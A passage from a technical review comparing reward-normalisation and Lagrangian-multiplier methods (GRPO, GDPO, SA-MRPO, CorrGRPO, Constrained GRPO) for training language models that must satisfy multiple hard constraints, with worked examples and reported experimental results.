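| C | +0.58 | +1.00 | −1.73 | −0.15 | 0 |
| D | −1.73 | −1.00 | +0.58 | −2.15 | −1.41 |

GRPO treats A and C alike because each misses one limit. Separate normalisation slightly favours A, because half the group misses the deflection limit but only C is too heavy. The sizes of the violations don't affect this, so A would still be favoured if it sagged to three times the limit.

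Separate normalisation can lose information too. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, two of three rollouts meet only the first constraint and the third meets only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives every rollout zero advantage. With equal weights, GDPO does the same, because each rollout meets exactly one of the two constraints, so the two sets of standardised scores are opposites and add up to zero. The paper states that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but this requires unequal weights.

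With three constraints, the scores need not cancel. Suppose two of four rollouts meet only the first constraint, one meets only the second and one meets only the third. GRPO again gives all four an advantage of zero, while separate normalisation gives −0.15 to the first two and +0.15 to the others. Liu and colleagues count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces the most. But that count is a weak measure of quality, because the extra signal in this example only favours the constraints that fewer rollouts met, and those may not be the ones that matter.

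### The full procedure

GDPO computes the advantages in three steps:

1. For each constraint, subtract the group's mean score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the constraint's weight and add them up for each rollout.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch, which covers many prompts, and divide by their standard deviation.

The third step, batch normalisation, stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds constraints. The sum of 16 standardised scores has a standard deviation of 4 if the scores are uncorrelated and 16 if they are perfectly correlated. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, some training runs failed to converge.

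Batch normalisation also compensates for groups in which every answer gets the same reward. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a single reward, batch normalisation multiplies GRPO's advantages by √(B/M), where B is the number of groups in the batch and M is the number whose rewards vary. In the first section's example with 16 constraints, about one group in five contained a feasible answer. With a pass-or-fail reward, the advantages in the groups whose rewards vary would then be about 2.2 times as large as GRPO's.

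The weights must be applied in the second step, because the first step cancels any scale the designer gave the raw scores. A completion bonus of 2 points gives the same standardised scores as one of 200. The designer should therefore make feasibility a separate reward and set its importance through its weight. A separate feasibility reward with a weight of 1 changes the beams' sums to −0.42 for A, +3.89 for B, −0.73 for C and −2.73 for D, so the near miss A no longer has a positive advantage.

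### How the weight of a constraint changes

Mroueh's formulas from the first section now apply to each pass-or-fail constraint separately. If a share p of the group meets the constraint, a rollout that meets it scores √((1 − p)/p) and one that misses it scores −√(p/(1 − p)), a difference of 1/√(p(1 − p)). In a plain total, the difference is one point, so separate normalisation multiplies the constraint's weight by 1/√(p(1 − p)).

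| Rollouts out of eight that meet the constraint | Weight multiplied by | Score if met | Score if missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 2.31 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 2.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 2.31 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 3.02 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | 0 | 0 |

Normalising each constraint's reward separately gives more weight to rare successes and rare failures. Both effects may help with hard constraints, since the update strongly reinforces the one rollout that meets a difficult limit and strongly discourages the one that breaks a limit the others meet.

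Separate normalisation reweights constraints only mildly in small groups. Among constraints whose rewards vary within a group of eight, the largest weight is only 1.5 times the smallest. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the standard deviation when one rollout succeeds: 0.33 in a group of 8, 0.24 in a group of 16 and 0.12 in a group of 64. Dividing by these values gives multipliers of about 3, 4 and 8. Separate normalisation therefore can't correct a large imbalance, such as 25 stress checks against one deflection check, unless the designer merges the repeated checks first.

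A constraint that half the rollouts meet still has the most influence overall, because the rollouts split evenly between meeting and missing it. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds up the advantages of all the successes, which comes to √(p(1 − p)) per rollout in the group, where p is the fraction of rollouts that meet the constraint. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would be p(1 − p). A constraint that one rollout in eight meets therefore has 66% of the influence of one that half meet, compared with 44% without the division.

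According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation in large groups changes the training objective from the success probability p to 2 arcsin √p, a rising function of p whose slope is the same factor, 1/√(p(1 − p)). GDPO does this for each constraint, so it maximises the sum of these functions, whereas training on a plain total of the rewards maximises the sum of the pass rates. Neither sum is the feasibility rate, because a model could meet each of two constraints half the time and never meet both together. This is another reason to reward feasibility separately.

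### When separate normalisation has no effect

If every constraint's scores have the same standard deviation σ within a group, dividing each score by σ before adding gives the same result as dividing the total by σ. The sums are then proportional to GRPO's advantages, so normalising separately can change only the size of the update. This is nearly the case when all the constraints have similar pass rates.

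A constraint that every rollout fails still provides no signal. On the 14-bus power grid, the Llama-based model satisfied about 4% of the balance equations before GRPO. At that rate, nearly three-quarters of groups of eight would contain no rollout that satisfies a given equation, so getting a signal from those groups would require a graded score.

Separate normalisation could help with the formatting problem from the same study, though nobody has tested this. In the earlier example, one unparsable rollout cut the lead of the rollout with the best power balance from 2.31 to 0.06. Suppose the designer instead normalises three rewards separately: formatting, the share of limits met and the share of balance equations satisfied. If every group in the batch looked like the one in the example, the lead after batch normalisation would be 0.92.

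Normalising every check separately would undo most of this gain, leaving a lead of only 0.11. The unparsable rollout fails the formatting check and all 19 limits, so those 20 standardised scores are identical and make up most of the sum. The designer should therefore group checks that tend to fail together before normalising them.

### GDPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. None of these is an engineering task, and no experiment used more than three rewards. The constraints concerned the answer's format, its length and whether its code ran, so the results provide little evidence about how GDPO handles physical limits that conflict with one another.

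In tool calling, the model has to choose a function and fill in its arguments. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table shows averages over five training runs for each trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
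| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

On the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

The 0% format result probably follows from the difference in scale. When all the rollouts in a group are equally correct and differ only in format, standard GRPO scales that difference up to full-sized advantages. Without the division, the difference stays at 1 or less, while differences in correctness in other groups can reach 6, so the format reward has little influence on the batch. The previous section suggested leaving out the division to protect a completion bonus, but a designer who does so should first put the rewards on comparable scales.

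In the mathematics experiments, models earned rewards for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, training with GDPO gave higher accuracy than GRPO in ten comparisons, lower accuracy in four and equal accuracy in one. The models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often in all 15. This fits the derivation, because the models soon met the length limit nearly every time, and separate normalisation gives extra weight to rare violations.

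Accuracy counted correct answers even if they were too long, so it isn't a feasibility rate, but that rate can be bounded using accuracy and the share of answers that were too long. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO answered correctly 50.2% of the time and exceeded the length limit 2.1% of the time, so between 48.1% and 50.2% of its answers met both requirements. With GDPO, the range was 52.9% to 53.1%. Before either training, the model was more accurate (55.4%), but 85.6% of its answers were too long.

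Liu and colleagues also tried to make correctness the priority. Cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. A gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers worked better. It raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. If length were a hard constraint, this could be a bad trade, because the feasibility rate could be anywhere from 45.4% to 57.7%. A gate therefore suits preferences such as price better than it suits a second hard constraint.

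In the programming experiments, the model earned rewards for the share of tests passed and for a short response, again with a gate. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on the four benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but on every benchmark GDPO's programs had fewer errors and fewer of its responses exceeded the length limit.

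### Reducing the weight of constraints that are nearly always met

GDPO's extra weight on rare failures can be a disadvantage if the model has almost mastered one constraint and still fails another most of the time. Wang, Chen and colleagues' method, SA-MRPO (August 2026), multiplies each constraint's weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is the average reward for that constraint in the batch, as a share of its possible range, and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 0, the method is the same as GDPO. For a pass-or-fail constraint, s is the pass rate. If the group's pass rate equals the batch's, the total multiplier works out as follows.

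| Share that meets the constraint | GDPO | SA-MRPO, γ = 0.5 | SA-MRPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 3.02 | 2.83 | 2.65 |
| 1/2 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 7/8 | 3.02 | 1.07 | 0.38 |

The correction can reverse the direction of a rollout's update. Suppose a rollout scores +1 on a constraint that 90% of the batch meets and −0.5 on another that only 20% meets. GDPO's sum is +0.5. With γ = 0.5, the corrected sum is 1 × √0.1 − 0.5 × √0.8 = −0.13, so training discourages the rollout.

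Favouring the difficult constraint should improve feasibility more, assuming that a percentage point of pass rate is equally easy to gain on either constraint. If the constraints are independent, the feasibility rate is the product of their pass rates, so raising one pass rate p by a percentage point improves feasibility in proportion to 1/p. The improvement is seven times as large at a pass rate of 1/8 as at 7/8. GDPO weights two such constraints equally, while SA-MRPO with γ = 1 weights them seven to one.

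Wang, Chen and colleagues first compared SA-MRPO with GDPO on mathematics, using rewards for correctness, length and, in some runs, format. SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per configuration. In a second experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model repeatedly with different random seeds. Average accuracy was 42.6% with GDPO and 49.9% with SA-MRPO at γ = 0.75, a gap several times the variation between runs. SAW, a method that sets the weights from how much each reward varies, reached 47.4%, and its difference from SA-MRPO could be due to chance.

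On the training dataset's own problems, SA-MRPO achieved a higher average correctness reward than GDPO (0.533 versus 0.448) but a lower length reward (0.923 versus 0.997). The method does not prevent a mastered constraint from slipping, although the constraint's weight rises again when its pass rate falls. A large γ is therefore risky for a hard constraint.

### CorrGRPO changes only the size of the update

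Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, published in September, keep the plain total and change only what GRPO divides by. The variance of a total is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of its rewards, including each reward's covariance with itself. A reward with a large range can dominate that sum. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for about 91% of it. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which doesn't depend on range:

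advantage = (total − mean total) ÷ √(sum of all pairwise correlations)

CorrGRPO uses the same denominator for every rollout in a group, so it multiplies all of GRPO's advantages in that group by the same positive number. For the four beams, it changes the advantages from 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41 to 0, +0.65, 0 and −0.65, which leaves A and C tied. It therefore changes how much each group counts in the batch but doesn't recover the distinctions that GDPO was designed to preserve.

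Even so, it beat GDPO on programming tasks. Hu and colleagues trained four models with seven rewards for properties such as valid syntax, running without errors and passing every test. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
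| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO was no better than GRPO on the three smaller models. This result is relevant to engineering tasks because the test's seven dependent checks are more like an engineering verifier than GDPO's original experiments are.

CorrGRPO's improvement over GRPO is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues gave each reward a weight of at most 0.6, so its standard deviation is at most 0.3, and CorrGRPO's denominator is usually larger than GRPO's. The improvement could come partly from smaller updates. Comparing CorrGRPO with GRPO at several learning rates would test this.

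### Groups with little variation

Neither GDPO nor CorrGRPO produces a signal when every rollout meets the same constraints. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues address this case in *MDP-GRPO* (June 2026), for written instructions with one to six constraints. They also point out that standardising discards the overall level of reward, so a group of mostly good answers can get the same advantages as a group of mostly bad ones.

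Their main remedy adds a comparison with a fixed standard. They imagine an answer that meets each of C constraints with probability 0.5, so the share it meets has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√C). An answer that meets a share r then scores

2√C × (r − 0.5)

If all the rollouts meet three of four constraints, GRPO's advantages are zero, but each rollout scores +1 on the fixed standard. MDP-GRPO limits the size of both the advantages and these scores, gives bad results more weight than good ones, and then takes a weighted average of the two, usually with 20% of the weight on the fixed standard. It also samples the rollouts at different temperatures, which makes them more varied.

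The fixed standard would have to change for hard constraints. On the 14-bus grid, an answer that meets every limit but satisfies none of the balance equations passes 19 of 33 checks and would score +0.87, so training would reinforce an unusable answer. Raising the standard to full satisfaction would give every infeasible answer a negative score. But training became unstable in one variant that set the standard halfway between the group's average and full satisfaction.

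On Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues' own test of 500 instructions, adding the fixed standard to GRPO raised the feasibility rate from 29.0% to 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B, but only from 24.8% to 24.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma's gain is little more than one standard error. With groups of four instead of eight, the fixed standard didn't help Gemma (28.5% against 28.6%), while varied temperatures raised its rate to 30.6%.

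In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and drop the prompts whose rewards vary least. They argue that when rewards hardly vary, the penalties that keep the model near its starting point dominate the update. With GRPO, filtering improved the best success rate on three of four tasks and lowered it on the fourth. For engineering tasks, the filter should use graded scores, so that it keeps prompts whose failed designs differ in score.

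### When a small reward takes over

Small differences in a reward are most dangerous when the model can earn that reward without getting closer to a usable answer. In Wang's July 2026 experiments, a prediction reward of this kind made agents fail nearly every household task, and lowering its weight didn't help. When every rollout in a group fails, the main reward is constant and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the prediction reward's weight, so the prediction reward determines the whole update.

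Separate normalisation offers some protection because the designer applies the weight after standardising, so the weight no longer cancels within a group. Wang tested a version that capped the small extra reward's contribution at its weight. Training didn't collapse, but the agents completed 27.9% and 32.1% of 140 tasks in two runs, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% in matching runs without the extra reward. Agents completed more tasks (52.9%) when the division by the standard deviation was removed, but agents trained that way without the extra reward completed 57.9%.

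GDPO's batch normalisation can weaken the protection further. Suppose the small reward has a weight of 0.1 and varies in every group, while the main reward has a weight of 1 and varies in only one group in ten. If the two are uncorrelated, the batch's standard deviation is √(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.33, and dividing by it makes the small reward count three times as much as the designer intended. If the main reward doesn't vary in any group, the small reward's weight cancels completely, as it does in GRPO.

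A reward can harm training even if the model cannot exploit it. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, success during training was 23.4%, compared with 49.5% without any extra reward, in one run each. A designer can keep numerical noise out of a graded score by rounding residuals to the simulator's accuracy before standardising them.

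## Adjusting constraint weights during training

SA-MRPO lowers a constraint's weight as its pass rate rises, but the designer can't specify the pass rate the task requires. In constrained optimisation, the designer sets a limit on how often the model may violate each constraint, and training raises the constraint's weight, called a multiplier, while violations exceed that limit.

### Why fixed weights are hard to set

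In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how often a search over fixed weights succeeds. A simulated agent had to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time and avoiding forbidden terrain and an empty battery 99% of the time. They subtracted a penalty for each violation and tried seven sizes of each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

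With the marker constraint alone, all seven runs met it and many also did well on the main task. With two constraints, only 2 of 49 runs met both and did well on the task. With three, none of 343 did. In the two successful runs, the terrain penalty was 20 times and 4 times the marker penalty, ratios a designer would be unlikely to guess. A finer search might have found good weights for three constraints, but each attempt requires a full training run.

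A fixed weight also tends to have too much or too little effect. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried five fixed weights on a drone task. At the tightest cost limit, the five policies had costs of 18.2, 16.5, 2.5, 0 and 0 times the limit. Policies with zero cost are safe, but they can earn less reward because they are more cautious than the limit requires. A method that adjusted the weight during training produced a policy with a cost of 0.23 times the limit.

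The best weight can also change during training, as the model fixes one violation and starts to commit another. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adjusted weights for rewriting an agent's instructions, without training the agent. Versions of its method with adjusted weights met every threshold in all six combinations of task and model, while no method with fixed weights did so in more than one.

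### How a multiplier changes

Suppose the designer wants cheap beams and allows a share dₖ of the answers to violate limit k. If vₖ is the actual share of violations, the problem is to maximise the average price reward while keeping every vₖ at or below dₖ. Lagrange's method combines the goal and the limits into one expression:

average reward − sum of λₖ × (vₖ − dₖ)

Here λₖ is the multiplier of constraint k. Training the model increases this expression. In practice, each rollout receives the main reward minus the multipliers of all the constraints it violates. After each batch, a second update adjusts the multipliers:

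new λₖ = λₖ + η × (vₖ − dₖ), or 0 if the result is negative

The step size η sets how fast the multipliers change. In the table, the designer allows a violation rate of up to 10% for each limit, η is 1, and both multipliers start at 0. The violation rates shown are hypothetical.

| Batch | Beams that sag too far | Beams that are too heavy | Deflection multiplier afterwards | Mass multiplier afterwards |
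|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 15% | 50% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 5% | 35% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.95 |

At first most beams sag, so the deflection multiplier grows faster than the mass multiplier. The model then produces thicker beams, which sag less but weigh more, and the mass multiplier overtakes the deflection multiplier, a shift that fixed weights could not have matched.

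The deflection multiplier still rises in the third batch, although sagging has already become much rarer. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this delay makes the multipliers overshoot and oscillate, so the model repeatedly violates constraints during training. They add two terms to the update, one for the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to reduce the same oscillation.

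Strict thresholds make the delay worse. If the designer allows 1% violations, a batch in which every answer fails raises the multiplier by 0.99η. A batch with no failures lowers it by only 0.01η, so it takes 99 of them to reverse that increase.

A multiplier can also grow without limit if the model can't find a way to meet the constraint. In an experiment in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this eventually made the agent's performance collapse. Dong and colleagues cap each multiplier. Roy and colleagues instead make the weights of the main reward and all the constraints add up to 1:

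λₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ (sum of exp(z) over the main reward and all constraints)

The update then adjusts zₖ. With three constraints and equal values of z, all four weights (one per constraint and one for the main reward) are 0.25. If one constraint's z rises by 3, its weight becomes 0.87 and the other three weights each fall to 0.04. One constraint can therefore dominate, but the update stays bounded.

### Constrained GRPO

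*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) combines these multipliers with GRPO. Each constraint has a cost of 1 if a rollout violates it and 0 otherwise, so the threshold is the permitted violation rate. The weights add up to 1, as in Roy and colleagues' method.

The designer can add the weighted reward and costs first and standardise the total, or standardise each part first and then apply the weights. Girgis and colleagues prove that adding first gives each standardised part an effective weight of

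λₖ × (standard deviation of part k) ÷ (standard deviation of the total)

For example, suppose eight of the 16 rollouts in a group violate the first constraint and two violate the second. Suppose also that the main reward varies little and the three parts are uncorrelated.

| Part | Multiplier | Standard deviation in the group | Effective weight if added first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
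| First constraint | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Second constraint | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.59 |

The main reward has more than half of the intended weight but the least influence, and the two constraints' order of influence is the reverse of what was intended. Doubling the second multiplier alone would raise that constraint's effective weight by only 40% and cut the other two by 30%, because the standard deviation of the total also grows. The standard deviations, and therefore the effective weights, would also differ in the next group. With separate normalisation, each standardised part has exactly the weight its multiplier specifies.

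The original Lagrangian penalises raw violations, not standardised ones. Adding the terms before normalising preserves their ratios within a group, because they are all divided by the same number. Normalising them separately changes those ratios, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. They argue that it makes the multipliers' effect more predictable and training steadier. It also strengthens the response to rare violations, which matters near a 99% target.

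A multiplier has no signal to scale when all the rollouts in a group score the same on a constraint. At a violation rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no violation. If every rollout fails a constraint, its multiplier would keep rising, which would only take weight away from everything else. Girgis and colleagues list this kind of stall as a limitation, so a designer should use multipliers only for constraints that the model sometimes meets.

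### The gridworld experiment

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders with a small neural network that moved through a 10 × 10 grid, a fifth of which was lava. The network earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and the constraints allowed it to step on lava or let its battery run low at most 1% of the time. Training ran for 512,000 episodes with each of five random seeds.

When the rewards were normalised separately, results varied less between seeds, and the violation rates rose towards the permitted 1% as the multipliers adjusted. When the rewards were added before normalisation, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers remained small.

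In a further test with fixed weights, a lava weight of only 0.01 nearly eliminated lava visits when the rewards were added before normalisation. This is probably the same effect that Wang found with the prediction reward, occurring here in groups where no rollout reaches the goal and only the penalties vary. Normalising each reward separately gave more gradual control and let the network reach the goal more often.

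For a hard constraint, though, a violation rate near zero is better than one near 1%. The gridworld experiment shows that separate normalisation makes training follow the designer's threshold more closely, but it does not show that separate normalisation produces more feasible behaviour.

### The driving experiment

The second experiment is closer to engineering design, because the model writes out a plan and a simulator checks it. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to write a car's path for the next four seconds. They first trained it to imitate recorded driving, then applied reinforcement learning on about 11,000 scenes, with 16 rollouts per scene.

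The NAVSIM-v2 benchmark multiplies four pass-or-fail checks by an average of softer measures such as progress and comfort. The checks cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. Constrained GRPO used the softer measures as its main reward and set a target of 99% compliance for the first three checks. The traffic-light check had no Lagrange multiplier because the model almost never ignored traffic lights.

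The table gives scores on 450 real scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones, in which the car starts from a poor position and has to correct its path. The last three columns cover only the real scenes.

| Training | Score, real | Score, synthetic | No at-fault collision | Within drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| GRPO, multiplied score as reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 |
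| GRPO, equal fixed weights, added first | 0.445 | 0.347 | 89.1% | 62.5% | 0.968 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, normalised separately | 0.623 | 0.385 | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| PPO, multiplied score as reward | 0.589 | 0.415 | 94.4% | 73.1% | 0.862 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 |
| Constrained GRPO, added first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 |

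Every method without multipliers, including one that gave 80% of the weight to the drivable area, scored worse than the model had before reinforcement learning. These methods increased progress but reduced safety.

Girgis and colleagues attribute the poor result of the multiplied score to the fact that one violation reduces the reward to zero. The softer measures may also have contributed. When every rollout in a group passes the checks, only these measures differ, and GRPO turns the differences into full-sized advantages. Such groups were probably common, because the model already passed each check in at least 79% of the real scenes. A reward based only on the checks would give no signal in those groups, but Girgis and colleagues did not test one.

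Separate normalisation raised the constrained model's score from 0.743 to 0.774 on the real scenes. With only 450 scenes, that difference could be due to chance. The difference on the synthetic scenes, 0.436 against 0.516, is too large for the choice of scenes to explain, but a second training run with each method could give a different result.

The multipliers' behaviour during training supports the same conclusion. When the rewards were added before being normalised, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum of 1, yet compliance never reached 99% and progress continued to increase. When each reward was normalised separately, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 steps while progress fell. Collisions became more frequent at about 2,500 steps, and the weight shifted to preventing them.

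PPO-Lagrangian, which applies multipliers to PPO, did better than Constrained GRPO on the synthetic scenes (0.536 against 0.516) and caused fewer collisions on both sets. However, its model made less progress and left the drivable area more often on real scenes. It also needs a second 3-billion-parameter network to predict rewards and costs, so the main advantage of Constrained GRPO may be that it needs less compute.

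### The arithmetic experiment

In the third experiment, three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct solved school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. The main reward was for short answers, and the constraints required a correct answer, the right format and a whole number. The targets for format and whole numbers were 99%. The correctness targets were 75%, 90% and 95%, from the smallest model to the largest, because a target beyond a model's ability can stall training.

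| Method | Correct, 1.5B | Correct, 3B | Correct, 7B | Tokens, 1.5B | Tokens, 3B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% | 347 | 753 | 328 |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 297 | 330 | 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, added first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 247 | 335 | 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 293 | 350 | 257 |

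GDPO normalises each reward separately but has no multipliers. Constrained GRPO has multipliers, and one version of it adds the rewards together before normalising them. The version that combines multipliers with separate normalisation was 3 to 16 percentage points more accurate than either of these at every model size. The largest model trained with GDPO wrote very short answers and was no more accurate than the 3-billion-parameter model trained the same way. At the largest size, PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate than Constrained GRPO.

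The comparison with GDPO depends on the weights GDPO used, which Girgis and colleagues do not state. Giving correctness more weight, or rewarding short answers only when they are correct, might have narrowed the gap. Multipliers are useful because the designer doesn't have to find those weights.

All the trained models met the correctness targets on the training problems, but none met them on the test problems, where constrained GRPO with separate normalisation fell short by 4 to 10 points. A multiplier responds only to violations in training batches, so a practitioner has to measure compliance on new problems.

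### Other tests of learned weights

Independent results are more mixed, with adjusted weights helping some models more than others. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compares nine ways of combining rewards, including Lagrange multipliers, when training models to give correct, short and clear answers to mathematics problems. With eight of the nine methods, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base peaked and then fell by at least 10 points, and with the ninth the model did not learn at all. Lagrange multipliers gave one of the highest final accuracies, about 44%, but the answers were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only fixed weights led to such a decline in accuracy.

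In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to finish tasks within a stated number of steps, tool calls or tokens. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Of the eleven training objectives they compared, the one that came closest to the best result on average combined a learned penalty for exceeding the budget with a penalty graded by the size of the excess. But a fixed reward of −1 for exceeding the budget generally produced the highest compliance, so a fixed penalty is a reasonable baseline for designers who care mainly about compliance.

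### Average compliance and feasible answers

A model can meet all its thresholds and still produce many infeasible answers, because the thresholds apply to averages. An average can hide failures in several ways.

If the cost can be negative, spare capacity in one answer can offset a violation in another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a threshold of zero, but the second answer is unsafe. The paper also reports a model whose average cost was below the threshold although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Its method counts only the positive part of each cost, as the residuals for the beams do.

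Pass-or-fail costs avoid that issue, but a low violation rate on easy problems can still offset a high rate on hard ones. If one problem in 50 has an unusually tight deflection limit, a model that violates the limit on half of those problems and no others would still meet a 1% threshold. Lamb and colleagues therefore keep a separate multiplier for each budget. For beams, a designer could group the problems by how tight their limits are and give each group its own multiplier.

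The third difficulty is that small violation rates add up. If a model meets each of 20 independent constraints 99% of the time, only about 82% (0.99²⁰) of its answers meet all of them. When constraints depend on one another, Boole's inequality still gives a lower bound on this share, because the probability of at least one violation is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities (*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, 2026).

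| Compliance with each of 20 constraints | Feasible answers if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 80% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 99.95% | 99% | 99% | 99.95% |

The same bounds apply to the driving results. With Constrained GRPO and separate normalisation, between 87.2% and 92.8% of the plans for real scenes passed all four checks, compared with 86.9% to 89.1% for PPO-Lagrangian.

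To guarantee a given feasibility rate, a designer can divide the permitted failures equally among the constraints, as *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) describes. For 99% feasibility with 20 constraints, each could fail only 0.05% of the time. Such a low rate is hard to measure during training, since only about one in every four or five batches of 500 answers would contain a violation of a given constraint. An equal split can also be stricter than necessary. *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) notes that it is usually too cautious for power grids when only a few constraints ever fail or when some always fail together.

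*Event Constrained Programming* instead uses a single constraint on the worst violation, which is equivalent to requiring feasibility. In GRPO, this would mean giving infeasibility its own cost, threshold and multiplier alongside those of the individual constraints. Girgis and colleagues did not test this. The threshold would then apply to the rate that matters, the share of answers that are infeasible, but it would still permit some infeasible answers.

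### Checking and repairing each answer

Training can't guarantee feasibility, so the verifier also has to check each of the trained model's answers before anyone uses it. If an answer fails, the simplest fix is to sample another. At a feasibility rate of 82%, three independent samples would all fail only 0.6% of the time.

However, samples for the same problem are rarely independent. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation*, tested models on seven routing, graph and scheduling problems. On one graph problem, 83% of a trained model's answers were feasible. If its failures were independent, eight samples would all fail on about one problem in a million, but all eight failed on 6% of problems. The failures must have been concentrated on hard problems, where more sampling helps least.

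Their system, FALCON, therefore adds a repair step that makes infeasible answers feasible and leaves feasible ones unchanged. For delivery routes, it splits any route that overloads a vehicle. The repair step raised the feasibility rate on that task from 85% to 100%, while the average excess cost over a reference solution rose only from 3.41% to 3.52%.

Repair can guarantee a feasible design only if the repair rule always succeeds. Splitting a route works if another vehicle is available, but thickening a beam until it stops sagging may make it too heavy. The verifier therefore has to check repaired designs too, and if none passes, the system should report that it found no feasible design.

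## Results when the model writes the design itself

In four studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers used a verifier to train models that write a whole design or solution. Training raised the feasibility rate in all four, but none compared separate rewards for each constraint with a single pass-or-fail reward. Cabral and colleagues made that comparison with PyGeoX, but their model wrote a program that could call an optimiser.

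### Four tasks and their rewards

*Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (Casey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to complete the two-dimensional sketches from which engineers build parts in computer-aided design (CAD) software. The model receives a sketch's points, lines, arcs and circles, then adds relations, such as making two lines parallel, and dimensions, such as the diameter of a circle. Both are called constraints in CAD, but they are the model's answer, not the requirements it has to meet. An answer is feasible if it fixes the position of everything in the sketch, contains nothing redundant or contradictory, and doesn't distort the drawing.

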